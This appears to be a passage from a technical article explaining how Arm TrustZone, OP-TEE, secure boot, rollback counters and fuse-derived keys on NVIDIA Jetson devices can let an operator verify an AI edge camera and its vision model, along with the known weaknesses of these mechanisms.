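# Arm TrustZone and OP-TEE as hardware roots of trust on AI edge devices

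## How an Arm processor keeps a secure world apart from the operating system

TrustZone is a security feature of the Arm processors in many phones, cameras, robots and vehicles. It divides a processor into a *normal world* and a *secure world*. The normal world runs a full operating system such as Linux and ordinary applications. The secure world runs a much smaller body of software in memory that the normal world cannot read. *Learn the architecture* (2020), Arm's guide to TrustZone, explains that separating the two in hardware lets a device have both a system like Linux, which is hard to secure because it is large and complex, and a small system that gives attackers fewer openings.

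OP-TEE (Open Portable Trusted Execution Environment) is an open-source operating system for the secure world. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected place for running code, such as the secure world. The chip company ST-Ericsson first developed OP-TEE, and Linaro, an engineering organisation for Arm software, now maintains it. Programs that run under OP-TEE are called *trusted applications*, or TAs. Most are small programs that keep keys, sign data or unlock a disk.

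A street camera, for example, might contain an NVIDIA Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer module with Arm cores and a graphics processor. The camera counts vehicles and pedestrians with a vision model and sends the counts to an operator in another city. A local contractor owns and services the camera. It runs Jetson Linux, and release 39.2 includes OP-TEE 4.6.0, according to NVIDIA's *OP-TEE*.

The operator wants to know whether the device is the camera they enrolled or a laptop imitating it, whether it started with the approved software, and whether its vision model is the approved one or a copy retrained to overlook certain vehicles. An intruder who has taken over Linux can forge the answers. For example, if a Linux program computes a fingerprint of the model file and reports it, the intruder can replace the program or alter its output before it reaches the network. A second program that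 watches the first has the same weakness. The answers have to come from a part of the device that the intruder cannot alter, and the operator needs a way to confirm that they came from there.

### Two worlds and four privilege levels

Arm processors run software at one of four *exception levels*, EL0 to EL3, and a higher number means more privilege. The name comes from the way the level changes: normally the processor has to take an exception (an interruption of the running program, such as a call for a system service) or return from one. The architecture does not prescribe what runs where, but Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), a companion guide on exceptions, describes a layout that standard software assumes. On the camera it looks like this:

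| Level | Normal world | Secure world |
|---|---|---|
| EL0 | ordinary applications | user-mode trusted applications |
| EL1 | the Linux kernel | OP-TEE |
| EL2 | a hypervisor, which runs several operating systems side by side, if there is one | nothing on Orin |
| EL3 | none | the secure monitor |

The prefix "S-" marks an exception level in the secure world, so S-EL1 is EL1 in that world. At EL0 to EL2, a single bit, SCR_EL3.NS, determines which world the processor is in. Only software at EL3, which always belongs to the secure world, can change that bit. An intruder with complete control of the Linux kernel therefore has no instruction that can change it.

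The kernel can request a switch with the *secure monitor call* (SMC), an instruction that raises an exception and takes the processor to EL3, where the secure monitor runs. The monitor saves the register contents of the world it is leaving, flips the bit, restores the other world's registers and returns to S-EL1. The monitor has to save and restore them because the two worlds share most registers and the hardware does not clear them during a switch. An ordinary application cannot execute an SMC, so it has to go through the kernel.

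### Closing memory and devices to Linux

Every memory access that leaves the processor is marked secure or non-secure. While the processor is in the normal world, every address a program uses translates to a non-secure physical address, whatever the Linux kernel writes into its translation tables. Arm suggests thinking of the mark as an extra address bit, so secure address 0x8000 and non-secure address 0x8000 are different locations. The caches store the mark too, so a lookup from the normal world never finds a secure entry.

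Software in the secure world can make both secure and non-secure memory accesses, so it can read Linux's memory freely, while Linux cannot read secure memory. This is useful for inspecting Linux, but it also makes a break-in to OP-TEE worse than a break-in to Linux.

The processor only attaches the mark. Hardware outside the processor has to act on it, because both worlds normally share the same memory chips. On many Arm systems this is the *TrustZone Address Space Controller* (TZASC), which divides memory into regions and blocks non-secure accesses to the secure ones. Only secure software can change its settings. Arm's TZC-400 model handles up to nine regions, which becomes restrictive when a model needs gigabytes of memory. A *TrustZone Protection Controller* (TZPC) stops the normal world from operating the controls of a device that belongs to the secure world (Wang, Shi and colleagues,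 *TZ-LLM*, 2026). Devices can also read memory directly, without going through the processor, but the TZASC lets only secure devices read secure memory this way.

Chip designers use their own equivalents. On NVIDIA's Tegra chips, which include Orin, firmware programs the region's start and size, and the memory controller then closes the region off, according to Trusted Firmware-A's *NVIDIA Tegra*. NVIDIA calls the region TZ-DRAM.

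This separation depends on the controllers being set correctly. sigma star's *TrustZone Intermezzo* (2026) describes how the normal world could compromise OP-TEE's memory on NXP's i.MX 8M chips unless the system had a recent OP-TEE version and the right setting.

### Hashes, signatures and derived keys

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fixed-length value called a *hash*. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, and finding a second file with that hash is infeasible, so 32 bytes can identify a model of many gigabytes. Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone can compute the approved model's hash and send it, including an intruder who is running a different model.

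A *signature* adds the missing secret, a private key that the signer uses to compute the signature from the data's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. Apertis' *op tee*, from a project that builds Linux for embedded devices, describes a simple use in which a cloud service sends a challenge, the secure world signs it with a private key that never leaves the secure world, and the service checks the result. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key had it applied to exactly those bytes, but not that the data is true.

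A *key derivation function* (KDF) computes new keys from a secret key and a label, for example K_disk = KDF(K_device, "disk"). The same inputs always give the same key, so a device can recompute K_disk at every start without storing it. Someone who steals K_disk learns neither K_device nor the keys for other labels.

### One request, from Linux to a trusted application and back

Suppose the camera's reporting program needs an hour's counts signed with a key that only a trusted application holds. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes the path this request takes on Jetson, and the Linux and OP-TEE documentation adds the details.

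1. The program calls a library that implements the TEE Client API, a standard interface from the industry body GlobalPlatform. It names the trusted application by its UUID, a long unique identifier, and passes a command number with its parameters.
2. The library hands the request to the OP-TEE driver in the Linux kernel. The counts themselves sit in *shared memory*, which has to be normal-world memory, since Linux cannot reach any other kind.
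3. The driver executes an SMC. The secure monitor, which NVIDIA builds from the open-source Trusted Firmware-A, passes the call to OP-TEE. (The newer Jetson AGX Thor has a further layer at S-EL2, named Hafnium, between the two.)
4. OP-TEE looks for the trusted application. If it is not in memory yet, OP-TEE needs the file, which usually lies in an ordinary Linux directory, /lib/optee_armtz. OP-TEE sends a request back to Linux, where a background program, *tee-supplicant*, fetches the file into shared memory. OP-TEE then loads it into secure memory and checks its signature.
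5. The trusted application signs the counts and writes the signature to shared memory.
6. Control returns along the same path, and the reporting program receives the result.

NVIDIA writes that a trusted application never initiates contact with the normal world, but the secure world does send requests and notifications to Linux once contact is made. The Linux kernel documentation's *OP-TEE (Open Portable Trusted Execution Environment)* shows considerable traffic in this direction, including the file request in step 4 and notifications by interrupt. The secure world depends on Linux for storage and typically for processor time. Arm concedes that this looks odd, since it lets untrusted software prevent trusted software from running, but replies that such an attack leaks nothing. The usual design protects confidentiality but does not guarantee availability. An intruder on the camera can stop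 the signatures from arriving, so the operator has to decide in advance how to interpret missing signatures.

The shared memory is a harder problem because malicious software can swap a request while it waits there. Secure-world code therefore has to treat everything that arrives from Linux as possibly hostile. Some requests are easy to check, but checking the vehicle counts is close to impossible because the trusted application has no independent data on the traffic. If an intruder on Linux submits false counts, the application will sign them, even though the signing key stays secure.

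### Trusted applications and pseudo trusted applications

The signing program in this example is a *user-mode* trusted application. It runs at S-EL0, below OP-TEE in privilege, and obtains services from OP-TEE through another GlobalPlatform interface, the TEE Internal Core API. Its file can sit on an untrusted disk because of the signature. OP-TEE's *Trusted Applications* gives the construction for the current unencrypted format:

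hash = H(header ‖ UUID and version ‖ program)

signature = RSA-Sign(hash)

Here ‖ means joining the pieces end to end, H is SHA-256, and RSA is the signature method. Changing even one byte of the program makes the signature invalid. However, an intruder can still reinstall an older version with a bug that has since been fixed, because its signature remains valid. OP-TEE keeps a database of version numbers to prevent this, but the protection works only if the device maker also turns on storage in a replay-protected part of the flash chip.

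By default, OP-TEE signs trusted applications with a 2048-bit development key whose private half is in the public source code. OP-TEE's *Porting guidelines* tell manufacturers to replace this key. If a camera's maker doesn't, anyone with root access to the camera could install their own trusted application. NVIDIA's *Trusted Application and Client Application Development* recommends a hierarchy of subkeys, so that several parties can sign their own applications without sharing one private key.

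A *pseudo trusted application* is an interface to code inside OP-TEE itself and, according to OP-TEE's documentation, "is not a Trusted Application". The code is part of the OP-TEE image and runs at S-EL1 with OP-TEE's full privilege, so a bug in it is a bug in OP-TEE. Developers accept this when they need something the standard interface does not offer, usually access to hardware. An older edition of NVIDIA's *OP-TEE* describes a pseudo trusted application, jetson_user_key_pta, that handles keys from the chip's hardware. A user-mode trusted application, hwkey-agent, fetches a key from it and encrypts data for a Linux program, which receives the encrypted data but never the key.

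### What "root of trust" means

A *root of trust* is a component that one has to assume works correctly, because nothing beneath it can check it. The standard example is the boot ROM, the unchangeable code on the chip that runs first at power-on. It checks the next piece of software, which checks the next, and so on up the boot chain. No earlier stage can check the boot ROM, so Arm says that "we must implicitly trust" it.

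"Trusted" in this sense describes a component's position in the system, meaning that if the component fails, everything that relies on it fails too. A "trusted application" is likewise a program that others rely on. Whether a component deserves trust depends on the quality of its design and on who has examined it. NVIDIA's *Understanding Security* names immutability and formal verification (mathematical proof that code meets its specification) as the foundation of a root of trust. Immutability keeps an attacker from changing the boot ROM, but it also keeps the manufacturer from repairing it, so a mistake there stays for the life of the chip.

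By the strict definition, OP-TEE is not a root of trust on a device where earlier software verifies it at start-up. Many documents use the term more broadly. In Arm's *Platform Security Model 1.1* (2023), the "Platform Root of Trust" is a set of hardware and firmware that the rest of the product relies on.

### What TrustZone leaves to the device maker

The same Arm document lists ten security goals for a device. Two are isolation and safe interaction across the isolation boundary. Others include a unique identity, proof of that identity and of the device's state, a guarantee that only authorised software runs, and the binding of sensitive data to one device. TrustZone's division into worlds does not achieve these other goals by itself. *PDRIMA* (Mao and Chang, 2025) similarly states that TrustZone alone provides neither complete secure boot nor remote attestation.

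In *secure boot*, each stage of start-up checks the signature of the next and stops if the check fails. Without it, an attacker can replace OP-TEE on the disk before the camera starts, and the hardware will shield the attacker's version from Linux. OP-TEE contains no code for anchoring this chain of checks, because each manufacturer does it differently and tends not to disclose the details.

OP-TEE also needs a device key, called the *hardware unique key*, from which it derives other keys, but the function that should fetch it is only a stub, a placeholder for the manufacturer to fill in. Under the guidelines, makers whose hardware has no such key should use at least a nonzero value. With an all-zero key, anyone could compute the keys that protect the camera's secure storage.

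*Remote attestation* means proving a device's state to a distant party with signed statements. Someone must certify the key that signs them, or the operator cannot tell the camera's key from one an intruder generated. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) points out that TrustZone lacks a central trust hierarchy for this purpose, unlike SGX, Intel's comparable technology. The device's manufacturer can still certify a key for the secure world's operating system.

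TrustZone also does not enforce memory encryption. The TZASC blocks forbidden accesses that pass through the chip, but it cannot stop someone who reads the memory chips from outside.

### Who might attack the camera

A *remote attacker with root on Linux* has broken in over the network and holds the highest privilege in the normal world. According to Mao and Chang, this attacker can run any code there, read and write all non-secure memory, take over tee-supplicant, replace trusted application files with older versions, and intercept or replay network messages. TrustZone's isolation is best suited to defending against this kind of attacker.

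*The device's owner* can do all of that and also has physical access to the camera, with unlimited time to copy or rewrite its storage. The contractor might want to sell the vision model or make the counts look better than they are. Wang and colleagues consider a similar attacker, a curious user who breaks into their own phone's operating system to steal a language model. TrustZone's protection here depends largely on who holds the signing keys. If the contractor can sign software for the secure world, TrustZone protects the contractor's secrets from intruders but doesn't protect the operator from the contractor.

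*A person with laboratory equipment* attacks the electronics by intercepting signals between the processor and memory, disturbing the power supply at a chosen moment, or opening the chip. Arm warns that off-chip memory is easier to read or modify than on-chip memory, and OP-TEE on the Jetson runs in TZ-DRAM, which is off-chip. If every camera in a series shares a key, extracting it from one compromises them all, which is why Arm's guide describes a different random key in each chip.

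## Secure boot and what a verified start shows

Secure boot checks signatures with a public key that an attacker must not be able to replace. *T-Edge* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual solution. The software image carries the public key, and the chip stores only a hash of it. The boot ROM hashes the key in the image, compares the result with the stored hash and, if they match, uses the key to check the signature. If an attacker signs an image with a new key and attaches that key, its hash will not match.

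The company that built the street camera around a Jetson module chose the key and put its hash into the chip. This company, the camera's *maker*, is separate from the contractor who owns the camera and the operator who receives its counts.

### The boot chain on Jetson Orin

On NVIDIA's automotive computers, the Arm cores that run Linux and OP-TEE are off at power-on, and two smaller processors start first, according to the company's guide *DRIVE AGX Boot Flow*. The Boot and Power Management Processor loads software from storage, and the Platform Security Controller (PSC) handles keys and cryptography. Each starts by running its own unchangeable code, called BootROM and PSCROM respectively.

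BootROM reads a *boot configuration table* from storage. The table contains a public key and the size, load address and hash of the next programs. On a production board with burned security fuses, BootROM checks that the key's hash matches the fuses and that the key verifies the table's signature (NVIDIA's *Boot ROM Core Concept* describes both checks). BootROM then loads PSC-BL1, a program for the security controller, and Microboot 1 (MB1). NVIDIA signs and encrypts MB1 with its own key, and the device maker adds a second signature (NVIDIA, *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow*).

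MB1 sets up main memory and configures the chip's firewalls. It then loads MB2, which runs on the main Arm cores. Trusted Firmware-A, OP-TEE and UEFI (the standard firmware that starts Linux) run after MB2. NVIDIA's *Authentication and Validation of Binaries* lists MB2, Trusted Firmware-A and the secure world's operating system among the programs that the loaders authenticate before use.

| What starts | What checks it | Whose signature | Where the trusted key or hash lies |
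|---|---|---|---|
| boot configuration table | BootROM with PSCROM | the maker's | hash in fuses |
| PSC-BL1 and MB1 | BootROM with PSCROM | NVIDIA's and the maker's | NVIDIA's key in PSCROM, hash of the maker's key in fuses |
| MB2 | MB1 | the maker's | hash in fuses |
| Trusted Firmware-A, OP-TEE, UEFI | MB2 | the maker's | hash in fuses |
| Linux kernel and its start-up files | UEFI | holder of a UEFI signing key | UEFI's key variables |
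| trusted applications | OP-TEE | holder of the application signing key | inside the OP-TEE image |

The fuse-based part of the chain ends at UEFI, which has its own keys. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot* describes a *platform key* (PK) that authorises changes to the *key exchange key* (KEK). The KEK authorises changes to two lists of certificates, *db* for those UEFI accepts and *dbx* for those it must reject. UEFI starts a kernel only if the signer's certificate is in db and not in dbx. It makes the same check on the device tree, which describes the hardware, and on the *initrd*, a small temporary file system with scripts that prepare Linux.

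These keys and lists are variables in rewritable storage, so a maker can change them after the sale, and an attacker may be able to as well. If the maker installed the keys from a running Linux system, someone with access to the UEFI menu can reset them. An administrator with the right signed file can also switch the checks off for the next start. NVIDIA recommends that makers of production devices install the keys when they first write the software to them. UEFI Secure Boot then stays on until someone writes the software again.

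UEFI doesn't check the camera's vision model or the program that counts vehicles. An intruder with root on Linux could replace the model, and the camera would still pass every check in the table at the next boot. To prevent this, the maker has to extend the chain with its own check.

### Key hashes, spare keys and algorithms

A fuse bit can change from 0 to 1 but never back. In NVIDIA's example, a fuse field with the value 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4, because 4 would require the lowest bit to return to 0. The maker writes a SHA-512 hash of its key to the fuses. This hash takes up 64 bytes, while an RSA key of the type Orin accepts takes up 384 bytes. The maker then burns another fuse, SecurityMode, which blocks most further fuse writes.

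Orin has room for three key hashes so that a device maker can revoke a leaked key. The maker has to burn all three hashes at the factory, and the keys must have the same type and strength. To revoke a key, the maker sets a flag in the boot configuration table and signs the new software with one of the remaining keys. The chip then permanently rejects the revoked key.

The spare keys add risk because all three keys work from the first day, so a thief who obtains any one of them can sign software that the camera will start. The maker cannot revoke the last key, so that key needs the best protection of the three, even though the maker may never use it. The newer Jetson Thor has 16 keys, 15 of them revocable, and a single fused hash covers the hashes of all 16.

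The boot ROM also limits the choice of signature algorithm, because no update can add a new one. Orin accepts RSA with 3072-bit keys and two strengths of ECDSA, which is based on elliptic curves. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* adds XMSS for Orin, which uses only hash functions. A large quantum computer could break RSA and ECDSA but is not known to be able to break XMSS. This matters for a camera that may stay on its pole for fifteen years. The maker has to choose before burning the fuses, because all three keys share one type. NVIDIA's main secure boot guide leaves XMSS out of its list for Orin, so a maker who wants it should test it on a sample board first.

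### The argument from a verified start

When a camera with secure boot starts, it is tempting to conclude that its software is sound. The argument has four premises:

1. The boot ROM works correctly.
2. The maker has burned the fuses.
3. Only the maker can use the signing keys.
4. Everything the maker has signed is good code.

Therefore, the camera started with good code.

The conclusion follows from the premises, at least for the software in the table. But each premise has failed on real devices or could easily fail, and the camera would start normally whichever one failed.

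### Flaws in the boot ROM

In 2018 the security researcher Katherine Temkin disclosed a flaw in the boot ROM of NVIDIA's Tegra chips, including the Tegra X1 in the Nintendo Switch and the Jetson TX1. The flaw was in recovery mode, which manufacturers use to load software over USB. Someone with physical access to the USB port could run unverified code, according to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2018-6242 Detail*. Temkin wrote in *Vulnerability Disclosure* that the flaw "compromises the entire root-of-trust" and exposes secrets stored in fuses.

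The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* (2018) reported from Temkin's account that NVIDIA could make small patches to this ROM in the factory but not afterwards, so devices already sold would keep the flaw. Cisco (2018), which used the chip in some of its products, released an update that permanently disabled a feature instead of repairing the ROM. The flaw affected chips older than the Tegra X2, so it does not affect Orin.

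A later flaw in Orin's UEFI firmware also let someone with physical access to the device load untrusted code. NVIDIA could fix this flaw with a software update, as the UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) announced, whereas no one could repair devices with the earlier one.

Researchers are still finding flaws in boot ROMs. At Black Hat Asia in 2026, Kaspersky researchers presented one in Qualcomm chips for phones, cars and industrial devices. OffSeq's *Breaking down the new Qualcomm chip vulnerability* reports that exploiting it requires physical access and that Qualcomm can fix it only in future chips. NCC Group found boot ROM flaws in UNISOC phone chips that don't require physical access. Malicious software that had gained high privileges on the device could use them to install a lasting backdoor. On a camera with a flaw of this type, a remote intruder's backdoor could survive a complete reinstallation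 of Linux.

### A developer board with unburned fuses

A Jetson developer board will start software that nobody has signed. If the security fuses have not been burned, the only BootROM check NVIDIA describes is a SHA-512 integrity check of the boot configuration table. This detects damaged storage but not deliberate tampering, since anyone can change the table and compute a new hash. If the developer supplies no signing key, the installation tool leaves the software unsigned on Orin, while on older Jetsons it signed the software with a key of all zeros (NVIDIA documented this in release 32.4.2).

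A board with unburned fuses can look secure from Linux, because a developer can enable UEFI Secure Boot without burning them. UEFI then checks the kernel's signature and reports Secure Boot as active. But nothing has checked UEFI itself, so someone who can rewrite the board's storage can install a version that accepts any kernel and still reports Secure Boot as active. NVIDIA strongly recommends also enabling the lower part of the chain, so that verification begins in the boot ROM.

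A camera could easily be deployed without its fuses burned. Burning them is irreversible, and a mistake can make a module permanently unusable, so a small company has good reason to postpone it during development. If the company then ships the same configuration, the camera works exactly as it did in the laboratory, so normal operation doesn't reveal the omission. An operator buying cameras should therefore ask for proof that the fuses are burned during production.

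### Published development keys

A maker can burn every fuse correctly and still leave a published key in place further up the chain of trust. Jetson Linux includes a development key for trusted applications and default keys for signing *capsules*, the packages that deliver UEFI updates. NVIDIA tells makers to replace both before production.

If a maker keeps the default capsule keys, anyone can prepare an update package that UEFI will accept, although on a fused camera the boot software inside still needs the maker's signature to run. Keeping the default application key is more dangerous. OE4T, a community project that builds Linux for Jetson devices, explains that the public half of this key is compiled into OP-TEE, so the maker signs an OP-TEE image that accepts applications from anyone who has downloaded the source code. Secure boot still starts that image because its signature is valid.

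A related failure did reach users. In March 2026 NVIDIA disclosed that some versions of its Jetson software set up a resource with an insecure default. An attacker could use it to reveal encrypted data on other devices with the same machine ID, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-24148*. The default weakened many devices at once, as a default signing key would.

Private keys can also leak. NVIDIA warns that a device's security depends on how well the maker guards the key file, and recommends creating it with a hardware security module (a device that generates and protects keys). If a thief copies the key, the maker can use the spare hashes to revoke it, but only on cameras that install the update. A contractor who holds the stolen key can block the revocation by keeping the camera offline.

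### Approved code with a flaw

A signature shows that the maker approved the code, but approved code can still contain flaws. Kaiser's *Security Advisory*, published by the security company ONEKEY in September 2026, described a flaw in a start-up script that NVIDIA supplies with Jetson Linux. Someone with physical access could use it to take full control of Linux early in the start-up process and recover the disk encryption key. The attack worked with secure boot enabled because, in Kaiser's words, "we exploit trusted code from NVIDIA".

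The flaw affected the Xavier, Orin and Thor series, including devices running release 39.2.0. NVIDIA fixed it in 39.2.1. If the street camera still runs 39.2.0, the contractor could take control of it while every signature remains valid.

The contractor could reinstall the old software after the update, because that software still has a valid signature, just as an old trusted application does. The same problem applies to Jetson Linux versions before 35.6.4 and 36.5, which have an earlier flaw in the same start-up code, recorded in NVD's *CVE-2026-24154*. Revoking the signing key after every bug would use up the spare hashes within a year or two.

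### Rollback counters

The usual reply is a counter that can only go up. NVIDIA's *Rollback Protection* describes how this works on Orin. Each component has a version number *v*, and the camera stores a minimum *m* for it:

- If *v* < *m*, the start stops.
- If *v* = *m*, the component loads.
- If *v* > *m*, the component loads, and the boot software can raise *m* to *v* by burning more fuse bits.

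The chip has too few fuses to give every component its own counter. Only MB1's configuration table has one, and its 128 bits (4 × 32) allow 128 increases. The table lists the minimum versions for MB2, OP-TEE and UEFI, and the maker's signature protects these entries. In NVIDIA's example, a developer installs version 3 of UEFI and then tries to return to version 1 without changing the table. MB2 stops because version 1 is below the table's minimum of 3.

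An attacker can try to get around this by restoring the old table together with the old UEFI, since the two match and both have valid signatures. Only the fuse counter can show that the table is old, and by default that counter never advances. For rollback protection to work, the maker has to activate the counter by burning another fuse, OptInEnable, and also increase the version numbers, which all start at 0 in NVIDIA's configuration file.

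If a device has two copies of the boot software, the lower of the two table versions determines whether the counter advances. The counter stays the same until the maker has updated both copies, because the camera would otherwise reject its backup.

The counters do not solve the contractor case, because the flawed script is in the initrd, and NVIDIA's configuration file has entries for OP-TEE and UEFI but none for the Linux kernel or the initrd. To block the old version, the maker can sign all current start-up files with a new UEFI key and add the old certificate to dbx. A camera that receives the new dbx before the newly signed files will not start.

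### A malicious image from the key's owner

None of these measures helps if the maker signs harmful software on purpose, a court orders the maker to sign it, or an employee with access to the key signs it. The device will accept the software even though the ROM and fuses work correctly, nobody has stolen the key, and the version number is the highest yet, because secure boot checks the signature and version number, not whether the code is harmful.

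Who owns the key therefore matters more to the operator than any detail of the boot chain. Shen and colleagues point out that TrustZone devices usually depend on a single vendor to compile and sign the whole secure-world image. The operator might prefer to hold the key, but would then be responsible for every update, and the contractor would have to trust the operator.

Another approach lets the operator judge the software. Shen and colleagues contrast *verified booting*, which stops if a signature check fails, with *attested booting*, which continues and has someone verify the software later. With attested booting, an operator can reject an image that the maker has approved, but the camera has to record what it started and have a way to report that record.

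### Why a verified start tells the operator nothing yet

Secure boot runs entirely inside the camera. If all checks pass, the camera starts but sends no message about the checks. A laptop imitating the camera can therefore send the operator the same counts.

If the operator asks for the camera's status, a program could send the output of a script, included in Jetson Linux, that reads fuse values. But an intruder can forge that output, as with any other Linux program, and the laptop can send the same values.

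The maker burned the fuses in its own factory, so it knows that this particular camera refuses unsigned software, as long as the ROM is sound. But even the maker cannot tell whether a message on the network came from that camera.

To verify a device, a remote user also needs a signed statement from it. In the design by Shen and colleagues, a provisioning service creates a private key inside each device and publishes the matching public key with the device's serial number. At start-up, the device uses the private key to sign a report containing its identity and a hash of the application. The user looks up the public key, checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one.

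The signature is only useful if unapproved software cannot access the key, which requires secure boot. On a Jetson with unburned fuses, an attacker could start a modified OP-TEE and use any key available to it to sign a report about software that never ran.

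## Keys held in fuses and who can use them

A camera can prove its identity only if it has a private key that an impostor lacks. On Jetson Orin, this key is derived from a 256-bit secret that the maker burns into the chip's fuses. How much a signature proves depends on who else has that secret, whether software can read it, and which programs can use it.

### Four kinds of data in fuses

| Kind | Example | Size | Secret? |
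|---|---|---|---|
| hash of a public key | the maker's signing key on Orin, plus two spares | 64 bytes each | no |
| secret key | SecureBootKey, KDK0, OemK1 and OemK2 on Orin | 32 bytes each | yes |
| version counter | minimum version of MB1's configuration table on Orin | 128 bits | no |
| tamper bit | Knox Warranty Bit on Samsung phones | 1 bit | no |

A public key's hash needs protection only against changes, since reading it doesn't help an attacker, but a secret key must also be protected against reading. On Orin, SecureBootKey encrypts the boot software, OemK1 protects a file of further keys, OemK2 can encrypt UEFI, and KDK0 is used to derive the camera's identity (key names are from NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File*). Orin's other fuses hold identity numbers and switches, such as one that disables a debugging port.

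A tamper bit permanently records that a device has run in an unapproved state. According to Samsung's *Hardware-Backed Security*, a phone with Knox, the company's security platform, sets its Warranty Bit when it detects an unsigned kernel or a disabled critical protection. The phone uses the bit's value when it decrypts keys tied to the device, so setting the bit makes those keys and the data they protect inaccessible. The owner may be able to use the phone again after a factory reset, but Samsung Pay and work profiles stay blocked. An employer can therefore tell that a phone once ran an unapproved kernel, even if someone has since reinstalled the original. NVIDIA's list for Orin has no such bit.

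### Why boot measurements do not go into fuses

Secure boot compares the hash of a public key with one stored in the device's fuses, and this hash stays the same for years. A *measurement*, the hash that a device computes of a program before starting it, changes with every software update, so it is not stored in fuses.

Fuses are badly suited to values that change, because a burned bit can't go from 1 back to 0. Replacing one SHA-256 hash with another would require resetting about 64 of the 256 bits on average. Using fresh fuses for each measurement would take 256 bits every time, twice the size of Orin's whole version counter.

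Devices keep measurements in registers or memory rather than in fuses. A Jetson uses *platform configuration registers* (PCRs), which return to their starting values at every restart. Samsung describes a similar division in a Knox white paper. The phone stores each component's hash in secure-world memory before loading the component. If a signature check fails, the phone either burns the warranty fuse or stops booting.

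A Samsung phone has a detailed record of the current boot and a single permanent bit about its past, while a Jetson has only the record of the current boot. If the contractor switched off UEFI's checks on a Jetson last month, ran a modified kernel and then restored everything, today's measurements would look normal.

### Deriving the endorsement key from KDK0

A *Trusted Platform Module* (TPM) is a standard component that holds keys and measurements. Many PCs have one as a separate chip. Jetson devices can run a *firmware TPM* (fTPM), a trusted application under OP-TEE. Each TPM has an *endorsement key* (EK), a key pair that identifies it, and a certificate for the public key.

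A TPM chip comes with its certificate installed. For an fTPM, someone has to create the key and certificate during production, as NVIDIA's *fTPM Provisioning* explains. The same guide describes how the camera arrives at its endorsement key:

1. PSC-BL1, the security controller's program, computes Silicon_ID = KDF(KDK0, Device_SN). Device_SN consists of a number for the manufacturer and the camera's serial number. Both are in fuses, and neither is secret.
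2. MB2 computes fTPM_Seed = KDF(Silicon_ID, constant) and passes it to OP-TEE in encrypted TrustZone memory.
3. The *fTPM helper*, a pseudo trusted application inside OP-TEE, computes Root_Seed = KDF(fTPM_Seed, constant).
4. The helper then computes the *endorsement primary seed*, EPS = KDF(Root_Seed, Device_SN, salt = EPS_Seed). EPS_Seed is a random number that the factory generated for this camera.
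5. When the fTPM starts for the first time, it obtains the EPS from the helper and stores it permanently. It generates the endorsement key from the EPS.

The constants are fixed labels. MB2 uses a different constant to derive a second key pair from Silicon_ID. The factory keeps the public key from this pair so that a certificate authority (an organisation that issues certificates) can recognise the chip.

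If a bug in OP-TEE leaked fTPM_Seed, an attacker could not use it to recover Silicon_ID or KDK0, but could combine it with EPS_Seed to compute the camera's endorsement key.

The hardware protects the early values better than the later ones. The first derivations happen in the chip's *security engine*, a hardware unit for cryptography that holds keys in *keyslots*. Software can tell the engine to compute with a key in a slot, but NVIDIA states that the processor cannot access the slot used here. fTPM_Seed then leaves the engine so that OP-TEE can use it. fTPM_Seed, Root_Seed and the EPS are therefore data in secure memory, and their secrecy depends on TrustZone and on the code in the secure world.

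The same fuses and seed always give the same EPS, but the endorsement key can still change. The fTPM can create both an RSA key and an elliptic-curve key, and the newer edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* warns that the code that creates the RSA key changed between Jetson Linux 36.4.4 and 38.4. After that update, a camera can produce an RSA key that no longer matches its certificate, so an operator who relied on that key might mistake the camera for an impostor. NVIDIA suggests keeping the old fTPM code, switching to the elliptic-curve key, or issuing a new RSA key and certificate.

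### The encrypted key blob

EPS_Seed and the certificates are stored outside the fuses, in the *encrypted key blob* (EKB), a file in the camera's ordinary storage that only the secure world can decrypt. The blob also holds keys that the maker chooses, such as those for encrypting the disk and protecting UEFI's variables. The maker could add a key that decrypts the vision model.

NVIDIA's *EKB* recommends OemK1 as the fuse key for the blob on Orin. The maker's tool first derives a root key from OemK1 and a random 16-byte value, FV, which it stores unencrypted in the blob's header:

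EKB_RK = AES(key = OemK1, FV)

It then derives one key for encryption and another for authentication:

EKB_EK = KDF(EKB_RK, "ekb", "encryption")

EKB_AK = KDF(EKB_RK, "ekb", "authentication")

The tool encrypts the contents with EKB_EK and a random starting value, IV. Finally it computes a *message authentication code* (MAC), a short checksum that only someone with the key can produce:

ciphertext = AES-CBC(key = EKB_EK, IV, contents)

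MAC = AES-CMAC(key = EKB_AK, content header ‖ IV ‖ ciphertext)

At each start, PSC-BL1 loads OemK1 into a keyslot, and a pseudo trusted application in OP-TEE has the security engine derive EKB_RK. The application checks the blob's MAC and decrypts the contents only if the MAC is correct. If an attacker changes a byte of the blob in storage, the check fails.

OemK1 stays in its keyslot until software clears it. No program can read it from there, but one with access to the engine could still use it to derive keys. NVIDIA strongly recommends clearing the slot after opening the blob, but leaves this to whoever writes the code that uses the key.

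On a board without a burned fuse key, OP-TEE uses a hard-coded test key. NVIDIA includes the script that builds a blob with this key in the OP-TEE source package, so anyone who has downloaded the package can decrypt the blob. Once the maker has burned the fuse that marks its keys as valid, or SecurityMode, the blob must use the real key.

In an older edition of its OP-TEE guide, NVIDIA notes that a new FV also changes the hardware unique key, from which OP-TEE derives its secure storage keys. Generating a new FV when updating the blob would therefore leave the camera unable to read its existing secure storage. NVIDIA added an option to its tool that copies the FV from the old blob.

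OemK1 is also usually shared between cameras. In the Orin templates of NVIDIA's *Production Workflow*, only KDK0 and the identity numbers vary from device to device, so every camera in a series gets the same OemK1 and SecureBootKey. NVIDIA's procedure encrypts the finished blob a second time with SecureBootKey, but someone who extracted both keys from one camera could decrypt the blob of any other camera in the series if they could copy its storage.

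### Key custody

*Key custody* is control over a key: who has copies of it and who can use it. When a manufacturer says that hardware protects a key, this can mean up to three things:

- *No other copies*: nobody outside the device has the key.
- *No readout*: nobody can read the key from the device.
- *Approved use*: only approved code can use the key.

Each claim can be false while the other two are true. For example, if the factory kept a list of keys, other copies exist even though nobody can read the fuses. If any Linux program can get a message signed with the key, a malicious program can misuse the key even if nobody has copied it.

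### Copies made in the factory

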